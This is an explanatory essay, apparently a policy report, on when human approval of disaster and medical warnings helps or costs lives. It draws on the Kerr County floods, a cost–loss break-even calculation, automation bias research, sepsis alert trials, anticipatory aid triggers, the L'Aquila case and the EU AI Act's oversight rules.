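When one person has authority over a warning, it may be delayed because that person is unavailable, as in Kerr County, or because they hold the message back while thinking it over, as witnesses say happened in Valencia. Canada's rule that senior managers must approve each outbreak alert carried the same risks.

Giving more people the power to send alerts helps only if they are not all unavailable for the same reason. If three officials can each be reached 90% of the time and their absences are unrelated, all three will be out of reach once in 1,000 times. At 3 a.m. they are all likely to be asleep, so the real chance is much higher, just as several ShakeAlert stations failed together because they shared a faulty link. The Weather Service office had two lead meteorologists on duty that night. Neighbouring Kendall County's emergency coordinator was awake at midnight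 with an "uneasy feeling" and opened the operations centre at 4:00. Kerr County's officials told legislators that rural counties need more state help with equipment and training, and a small county may struggle to pay for a night shift.

Officials also fear overreacting. Kerr County officials said they had been reluctant to "cry wolf" by ordering evacuations, according to WTOP News' *Texas Hill Country floods test new warning systems* (2026). Thomas testified that the forecasts had looked much like earlier ones that had not led to floods. That may well be true, because flash-flood warnings are often false, but it is a weak reason to do nothing when putting one person on watch or sending a message to riverside campsites takes little effort.

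Officials in Valencia worried that a message would be unlawful, and officials in Lahaina worried that it would send people the wrong way. Both concerns were reasonable, but raising them during an emergency means weighing them while the danger grows. Before the emergencies, lawyers in Valencia could have settled whether confinement was legal, and Maui could have taught residents what a siren means during a fire.

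CodeRED mainly reached people who had signed up for it, and the riverbank was full of visitors on the holiday weekend. The county had been able to send alerts to every phone in an area since 2021, when it connected CodeRED to the federal system. One county commissioner had voted against the connection, saying it wouldn't "change anything". CBS News' *Timeline shows when emergency alerts warned of Texas flood disaster* lists 22 Weather Service warnings for the Kerrville area on July 4 and none from the local authorities.

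Some warnings also did not include advice on what to do. From 3:35 a.m., the Weather Service's full warnings told people to move to higher ground, but none of the four alerts it sent to phones between 1:14 and 5:34 a.m. did. The alerts told people not to travel unless they were "fleeing an area subject to flooding", which someone in a riverside cabin could have taken as a reason to stay put. The 4:03 alert used about 265 of the 360 characters that newer phones accept, so there was room for "If you are near the river, walk to higher ground now."

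### Would an automatic local alert have helped in Texas?

Kerr County's residents already had alerts that no local official could delay. When a Weather Service forecaster issues a flash flood warning with a high enough damage rating, it goes to phones in the area without county approval. Many people still did not get the message because they had no signal or had turned alerts off, and others slept through it. Some who read it were not worried because the area floods often.

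The local forecast office may have added to that problem. The lowest level of flash flood warning does not go to phones, so the office had decided to rate every warning as at least "considerable". As a result, more people get each warning, but they can't tell an ordinary flood from an exceptional one by whether the phone sounds. Another alert at 3 a.m. would probably have changed little for people who had already missed or dismissed the earlier ones.

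A siren triggered automatically by a river gauge would have been more useful, because it could wake people and would sound only when the water was rising nearby. The Hunt gauge reported every 15 minutes, and each reading took another six or seven minutes to arrive. A siren set to go off at flood stage would have sounded by about 3:22, roughly 100 minutes before the county's alert and more than two and a half hours before the river reached flood stage at Kerrville.

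It would have come too late for Camp Mystic, where water was already entering cabins. The river's South Fork also had no gauge upstream of Hunt. A trigger based on rainfall could have worked at the camp. At 1:45 Eastland told his son that two inches (5 cm) had fallen in the past hour. If the camp had decided in advance to evacuate everyone after that much rain, it would have started 75 minutes earlier.

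The Guadalupe flooded again in July 2026. By then, Kerr County had installed sirens. The county sent 59 phone alerts through CodeRED and the federal system, starting at 1:36 a.m. on July 16, then sounded three sirens as the water rose, according to The Kerr County Lead's *Officials* (2026). Two people died across the region, one of them in Kerr County. At Comfort, farther downstream, the river rose slightly higher than in 2025.

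This is encouraging, but it is a poor test of the alerts. The rain was less intense and fell over several days, often in daylight, and residents had watched neighbouring areas flood for the previous two days. The river stayed much lower around Hunt, where the worst damage had occurred in 2025. The 2025 flood was also fresh in people's memories, and Kay Steadham, who lives in Center Point, downstream of Kerrville, thought people took alerts more seriously this time. The Weather Service said it had not changed its approach to warnings, so the better response came more from local preparation and the slower flood than from better federal alerts.

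The new systems still missed people. WTOP News found no record of wireless alerts from agencies in hard-hit Uvalde County. In Batesville, in a neighbouring county, Kat Sprawls had set her phone to do-not-disturb and woke only after a friend called five or six times. In Comfort, volunteer firefighters sounded the sirens again about an hour later because some people who had heard them were still lingering.

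## When should a person approve a warning before it goes out?

A duty officer who checks an alarm can stop a false one from reaching the public. But the check uses up lead time, and the officer may also stop a true alarm by mistake. A simple calculation shows roughly when the check is worthwhile.

### The break-even delay

In the invented town, a hazard strikes on one day in 1,000. The detector catches 95% of these events and raises a false alarm on 1% of harmless days. An evacuation costs 1 unit and avoids a loss of 50 units. Suppose an officer checks every alarm and rejects 80% of the false ones and 5% of the true ones. The table shows the results over 100,000 days, assuming the check takes no time.

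| | No check | Instant check |
|---|---|---|
| True alarms that become warnings | 95 | 90.25 |
| False alarms that become warnings | 999 | 199.8 |
| Cost of evacuations | 1,094 | 290 |
| Loss in events without a warning | 250 | 487.5 |
| Total cost | 1,344 | 778 |

An instant check would reduce losses by about 566 units. A real check takes time, and in that time some people lose the chance to get out. Without delay, the 90.25 true warnings that pass the check could avoid 90.25 × 50 = 4,512.5 units of loss. The check therefore reduces losses overall only if the delay lowers that figure by less than 566 ÷ 4,512.5, or about 12.5%.

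For other cases, let N be the number of false alarms for each true one, r the share of false alarms that the officer rejects, and m the share of true alarms that the officer rejects. With C and L as the cost of acting and the loss it avoids, the check pays when:

d < (r × N × C − m × (L − C)) ÷ ((1 − m) × L)

In the town, N is about 10.5. At the detector's strict setting it is only about 1.4, and even an instant check makes the town worse off, because the officer's rejection of a few true alarms loses more than the rejection of false ones saves. The same happens at the normal setting if the officer rejects more than about 17% of true alarms, or if the avoidable loss is more than about 170 times the cost of acting. A check is most useful when most alarms are false and the response is expensive. It is a poor idea for precautions that take little effort, such as crouching under a desk.

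More delay is acceptable if false alarms make people less likely to respond to warnings. If unchecked alarms made residents 10% less likely to leave, the check would be worthwhile unless the delay caused more than about 21% of the avoidable loss.

Staffing is an argument against a small town running its own check. With about four alarms a year, the check saves the town about two units, the cost of two evacuations. But keeping one desk occupied day and night takes about five full-time staff. A small town would do better to share an officer with its neighbours or let a national centre do the checking.

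### Earthquakes, floods, slopes and outbreaks

For earthquakes, approval can take a few seconds at most. If the first alert goes out after 8 seconds, it arrives in time for people more than 28 km from the source. If people are spread evenly over the area between 28 km and 100 km away, a check of about four and a half seconds would leave an eighth of them with no warning and shorten the warning for the rest. The check would also catch few false alerts, since almost every Android alert is for a real earthquake.

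Floods allow more time. In the earlier example, a warning six hours ahead avoided a loss of 50 units and one two hours ahead avoided 30. If the value falls steadily in between, each hour of waiting reduces it by 5 units, or 10% of the original 50, so the town could take about 75 minutes to check the warning. For a flash flood one hour away, if the value falls steadily to zero as the water arrives, the limit would be between seven and eight minutes. That is enough time for an officer who is awake to look at the radar and phone someone upstream, but not for one who has to drive to the office.

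When a slope speeds up over weeks, as at Blatten, engineers have days to debate a warning. They would have no time to check one once the slope was hours from collapse, so they need to decide beforehand what movement will trigger an evacuation. A brittle dam like the one at Brumadinho collapses too suddenly for anyone to check a warning first.

Outbreaks leave the most time for a person to check a warning before it goes out. Suppose infections double every three days, and prompt action would hold the harm to a tenth of what it would otherwise be. Waiting three days would double the remaining harm to a fifth, losing about 11% of the benefit of acting promptly. The Robert Koch Institute takes a median of two days from signal to report, which is within that three-day wait. Checking is also more worthwhile for outbreaks because most signals come to nothing and responses such as stopping flights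 are very expensive.

### What a person can notice

Just after midnight on September 26, 1983, Stanislav Petrov was on duty at a Soviet command centre near Moscow when the satellite warning system reported an American missile launch, and then four more. Petrov told his superiors it was a false alarm. He reasoned that a real first strike would involve hundreds of missiles, not five, and ground radar had not confirmed the launches. The satellites had mistaken sunlight reflecting off high clouds for rocket exhaust.

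Petrov used his knowledge of what a real attack would probably look like, which the system left out. The case is also extreme, because a Soviet response to a false alarm could have started a nuclear war, while a needless evacuation costs a town some wages. Petrov later said that he had not been certain, and that colleagues with purely military training might have reported the launch as real. One officer's good decision is little evidence of how often other officers would reject a false alarm.

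Some faults are obvious to anyone who looks. In June 1980, a failed computer chip made American warning displays show constantly changing numbers of incoming missiles. Officers noticed that the numbers made no sense and that the sensors showed no missiles. A weather forecaster can also quickly spot a rain gauge that reports a downpour under a clear sky. But engineers can often write software rules to catch such faults once someone has described them, so the case for human approval is stronger for faults that nobody anticipated.

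SAPEA's *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency and Crisis Management* (2025), a review by European science academies for the European Commission, concludes that AI does well at standardised tasks with plenty of data, such as monitoring for floods and wildfires, but is not yet well suited to new situations or to moral choices and trade-offs. Ordering a hospital evacuation involves such a trade-off, because moving the patients may kill some of them.

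People who want officials to keep control also worry about coordination. In Domestic Preparedness' *Keeping Humans in the Loop*, Justin Kates, who plans for emergencies at a US convenience store chain, and Emily Martuscello, who directs emergency management in Nashua, New Hampshire, describe an imaginary flood. An AI system sends alerts and evacuation routes straight to phones while officials are still meeting, and residents set off before anyone has checked the routes. That could put people on roads that rescuers need, or on a bridge the police have just closed. But the forecast in the story is not wrong, and the residents have started early. The problem is that the officials were still meeting, and an approval step would not solve that.

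### Trusting the machine too much

Human approval is useful only if the person actually checks the warning. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a computer's advice, or lack of advice, instead of one's own judgment. In an experiment that Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published in 1999, students did a simulated flying task while watching a set of gauges. Some had a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid missed an event, those students caught it 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students with no aid. When the aid gave advice that the gauges contradicted, students followed it about two-thirds of the time, although the researchers had told them that the gauges were always right.

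Wrong automated advice can mislead experts too. In a 2023 study by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was right, the radiologists gave the correct rating about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced were correct 20% of the time and the most experienced 45%.

Adding a second checker may not help much. In a later experiment by Skitka's group, two-person crews made about as many of these errors as people working alone. Telling students they would have to answer for the accuracy of their decisions reduced errors in one experiment, but professional pilots in a flight simulator did not improve when told something similar.

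Reviewers can also reject true alarms. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had volunteers look for tools in cluttered pictures, a task like baggage screening. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. In the town, 8.7% of alarms are real. If an officer rejected 16% of those, the break-even share would fall from 12.5% to about 1.4%, leaving almost no room for delay. An officer who can phone an upstream village has better evidence than a volunteer glancing at a picture, and may well reject fewer. But the assumed 5% is probably optimistic for an officer who has seen a long run of false alarms, as the staff who explained away the Marshall leak alarms thought they had.

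Fear of blame also distorts the human check. An officer who expects to be punished for a missed disaster but not for a needless evacuation will approve every warning, so the check only adds delay and leaves the town slightly worse off than having no check. An officer who fears ridicule for false alarms will hold warnings back, which can leave the town much worse off.

Supporters of more automation can also point to systems that already work without human approval. The Dutch government automated the decision to close the Maeslant storm barrier near Rotterdam because it expected people under pressure in a storm to make more mistakes than the software. Staff are on hand and can intervene. In December 2023, high water triggered an automatic closure for the first time. One closure is not much of a record, and closing the barrier needlessly would mostly inconvenience ships.

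### Sepsis alarms in hospitals

There is much better data on how people check machine alarms in hospitals, because hospital software raises thousands of them. Some of these alarms are for sepsis, a reaction to infection that damages the body's own organs. Patients with sepsis do better with early antibiotics. Software scores each patient's risk from the medical record, often every 15 minutes, and when the risk is high it alerts a nurse or doctor, who decides whether to treat.

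The most widely used US sepsis prediction program comes from Epic, a medical records company. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) tested its first version on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. The program alerted staff in 18% of stays but missed 67% of the 2,552 sepsis cases. Its area under the ROC curve was 0.63, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* reports a precision of 12%, so staff would have to examine about eight flagged patients to find one case.

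Epic had reported an area under the curve of 0.76 to 0.83. Karandeep Singh, who led the Michigan work, attributes the difference to how sepsis was defined. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician ordered tests or drugs, so the program learned partly to predict what doctors already suspected. Even an accurate warning gives no lead time if the reviewer already knows about the problem.

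The second version of Epic's sepsis prediction model performs better than the first. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 patient visits at four US health systems. With the threshold set to catch 60% of cases, its precision ranged from 13% to 26%, against 7% to 14% for the old version. The score that caught 60% of cases was 14 at one health system and 37 at another, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could get far more alarms or miss far more cases than it expected. Correct alerts typically came 1.4 to 7.1 hours before doctors showed signs of suspecting sepsis.

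Those figures count each visit once, at the first alert, but staff receive each alert separately. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* tested the same version at another site and found a precision of 14.5% when counted by hospital stay but only about 4% when counted by individual prediction, or 24 false alerts for every true one. Wong and colleagues suggest silencing repeat alerts for eight hours.

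Staff often stop looking at alarms like these. According to *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, staff at one major health system acknowledged only 13% of Epic's sepsis alerts in 2023. TREWS, a rival program that Johns Hopkins University developed with nurses and doctors, alerts staff only after a sign of organ damage. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* reports that clinicians evaluated 89% of its alerts and confirmed sepsis in 38% of those. Precision probably explains part of the difference, but TREWS was also better suited to how staff worked.

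Four studies measured what happened after hospital warnings went out. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* reviews two of them, the TREWS study and a Thai trial. Critical Care Reviews summarises a large Saudi trial called SCREEN. Rutgers Health's *RWJBarnabas Health and Rutgers Researchers Find AI Tool Helps Detect Patients* describes a 2026 study of an Epic program that looks for any serious decline, not only sepsis.

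| Study | Comparison | What staff did | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| TREWS, 5 US hospitals | Alerts confirmed within 3 hours against other alerts, not randomised | Evaluated 53% of alerts within an hour and 73% within three | 18.7% lower risk of death |
| SCREEN, 5 Saudi hospitals, 60,055 admissions | Randomised: wards with visible alerts or silent ones | Nurses acknowledged 73% of alerts and doctors 72% | Deaths 3.2% with alerts and 3.1% without; 15% lower risk after adjustment |
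| Thai hospital, 574 sepsis patients | Randomised | Gave antibiotics within an hour to 68.4% of patients, against 60.1% | Typical wait for antibiotics 46 minutes, against 50 |
| Epic Deterioration Index, 11 US hospitals, 23,132 patients | Before and after | Called rapid response teams in 37.5% of stays, against 25.3% | Deaths 18.6%, against 23.1% |

The largest reported benefits come from the weakest comparisons. Doctors did not choose at random which TREWS alerts to confirm quickly, and a ward with spare staff may both answer alerts faster and treat patients better. HealthDay's *FDA Approves AI Sepsis Tool That Detects Infection Hours Earlier Than Doctors* (2026) reports Johns Hopkins' claim that TREWS has cut deaths by nearly 20%, which is close to that non-randomised figure. In the Rutgers study, the odds of death were 24% lower before adjusting for how ill the patients were and 18% lower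 after. Other changes over the same period, including staff training, may account for some of the remaining reduction.

SCREEN is the strongest test, but it is hard to interpret. Raw death rates were almost the same with and without visible alerts. The 15% reduction appears only after the researchers adjusted for differences between wards and periods. Adjusting was reasonable, since 11.8% of patients on wards with visible alerts had COVID-19 at admission, against 5.2% on the others, but the result depends on the adjustment being right. Wards with visible alerts also had more gut infections with *C. difficile*, which antibiotics can bring on, and more patients who needed dialysis. *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments* pooled 18 studies and found a 19% lower risk of death with alerts. On balance, the alerts probably help, but by less than the 19% figure suggests.

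None of these studies compared alerts that a person had to confirm with treatment that started automatically, so they don't show whether the human check itself saved lives. They do show that a check can be slow. Even with TREWS, where staff looked at most alerts, 47% had no answer after an hour and 11% never got one. If a flood office did as badly, the unanswered alarms alone would mean failing to prevent 11% of the avoidable loss, nearly all of the town's 12.5%. A flood officer with four alarms a year and no patients to care for should do better, provided someone is on duty.

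### Sending unless someone objects

Under an approval rule, a warning isn't sent if the duty officer doesn't respond. A system can instead prepare the message, call the officer, and send it after a set time unless the officer cancels. In the town, suppose that nobody answers one alarm in ten. Over the 100,000 days, about 109 alarms would go unanswered, of which 9.5 would be real. Sending all of these warnings would cost 109 units in evacuations, while sending none would cost 475 in avoidable losses. By the cost–loss rule, the system should send an unanswered warning whenever the alarm's precision is higher than the cost of acting divided by the avoidable loss, which is 2% here.

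The waiting time before a warning goes out automatically can vary with the hazard, from half an hour for a river flood to a few minutes for a flash flood. In Kerr County, where two officials missed the forecasters' calls, an automatic message would have gone out while they slept. But a sensor fault at 3 a.m. would also wake the town, and an officer who knows the message will go out anyway may not bother to check it. The officer also needs a prepared correction, which Hawaii did not have in 2018.

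With tiered alerts, the need for human approval can depend on how disruptive the response would be. A weak signal can automatically wake the duty officer and sound a siren at a riverside campsite, where people only have to walk uphill. Emptying a hospital or closing a port can wait for a person's approval. Tiers avoid a single threshold for users who would face very different levels of disruption, but each tier has to lead to a different action, or people will treat them all alike.

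Machines can also save time after a person has approved a warning. Most of the delay to Kerr County's own alert came after the sergeant had approved it. In the Fiji Sun interview, Andrew Tupper of the WMO suggests that forecasters write the official cyclone warning and that AI then translate it into every local language, distribute it, and look for signs that people are responding.

### Triggers that release aid before a flood

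Pre-agreed triggers let people decide in advance, when nobody is in a hurry. The National Center for Disaster Preparedness cites the UN's definition of anticipatory action, which combines a trigger, a list of activities and money, all arranged in advance. Planners test past forecasts against different costs and losses to find the threshold at which acting early would have cost less than the losses it prevented.

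Some of the best evidence comes from Bangladesh. In July 2020 the UN used a two-stage trigger for floods on the Jamuna river. A forecast up to ten days ahead put aid agencies on standby, and a second, about five days ahead, released $5.2 million. The World Food Programme then sent about $53 by mobile phone to each of some 23,000 households before the flood peaked. Ashley Pople, Ruth Hill and colleagues compared these households with similar ones that did not receive the money. Recipients were 36% less likely to go a day without eating during the flood, and three months later they were still eating somewhat better and had lost fewer assets. However, the researchers did not choose the households at random, and because they compared cash with no cash, their results are better evidence for the value of cash than for the value of sending it early.

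The threshold can be lower here because a false trigger does less harm than a false evacuation. A poor family can still use the $53 if the river stays low.

A trigger can also fail to release money when the model behind it is wrong. Malawi bought drought insurance from African Risk Capacity, an African Union agency, for the 2015–16 season. The agency's software estimated that the drought had affected about 21,000 people, too few for a payout, while the government counted 6.5 million. The software had assumed a slower-growing variety of maize than most farmers had planted. The agency corrected the assumption and paid about $8 million, months after people had needed the money. Someone should therefore be able to release the money when a trigger agreed in advance fails. Giving someone the power to block a payout is riskier, because it brings back the delay the trigger was meant to remove.

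### Who answers for a warning

On March 31, 2009, after months of small tremors around the Italian city of L'Aquila, six scientists and Bernardo De Bernardinis, the deputy head of the civil protection agency, met to assess the risk. De Bernardinis told a television interviewer that the tremors were favourable because they released energy, and agreed that residents could relax with a glass of wine. Six days later a magnitude 6.3 earthquake killed 309 people. Relatives testified that some victims had stayed indoors that night because of the reassurance.

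In 2012 a court convicted all seven of manslaughter and sentenced each to six years in prison. An appeal court cleared the scientists in 2014 and cut De Bernardinis's sentence to two years, suspended, and Italy's highest court upheld that ruling in 2015. Many scientists protested that the first court had punished a failure to predict an earthquake, which nobody can do. The prosecutors' case was about false reassurance, and the one conviction that stood was for that.

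If officials face prison for reassuring people but no penalty for frightening them, they will warn too often or refuse to speak. The National Center for Disaster Preparedness notes that in the United States, responsibility tends to rest on a single emergency manager, and that local managers are taking on more of it with fewer resources. An agency can reduce the pressure by recording the threshold for issuing a warning and the reasons for it beforehand, then judging the officer by whether they followed the rule.

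It is harder to determine who is responsible when a company sends the warning. According to the National Center for Disaster Preparedness, some governments welcome Google's flood alerts going directly to the public, while others use Google's forecasts in their own or keep control of every message. The American law that created phone alerts protects the mobile operators that carry them from lawsuits, but it was not written for a company that decides when to send an alert. In the EU, a new directive on defective products covers software put on the market after December 9, 2026, including free software that a company supplies as part of its business. The directive does not treat information as a product, so a court might have to decide whether a missed earthquake alert is a software defect or wrong information. SAPEA's policy options include clearer legal responsibilities for joint public and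 private operations.

A court can hold an agency responsible for a threshold it chose or a sensor it failed to maintain, whether or not an officer approved the warning. Requiring approval may even put the blame on the wrong person, such as a junior officer who had two minutes to judge a forecast that senior managers had chosen to rely on.

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of AI systems that it classes as high-risk. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, override its output and stop it. The Act requires two people to confirm a result only for certain systems that identify people from biometric data. For other high-risk systems, it would generally be enough to have a person who monitors the system and can intervene.

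The high-risk list includes AI used as a safety component in road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, and the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity, as well as AI that sorts emergency calls. It does not name public warnings of earthquakes, floods or storms, or oil pipelines like the one at Marshall. A siren that sounds at a river level chosen by engineers would usually not count as AI.

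These duties were due to start on August 2, 2026, but an amending regulation, in force since July 27 according to the law firm Cooley, postponed them. The rules for critical infrastructure now apply from December 2, 2027, according to the National Law Review and AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator. Until then, a European grid company can use AI in its control room without meeting the Act's oversight rules, though other safety laws still apply.
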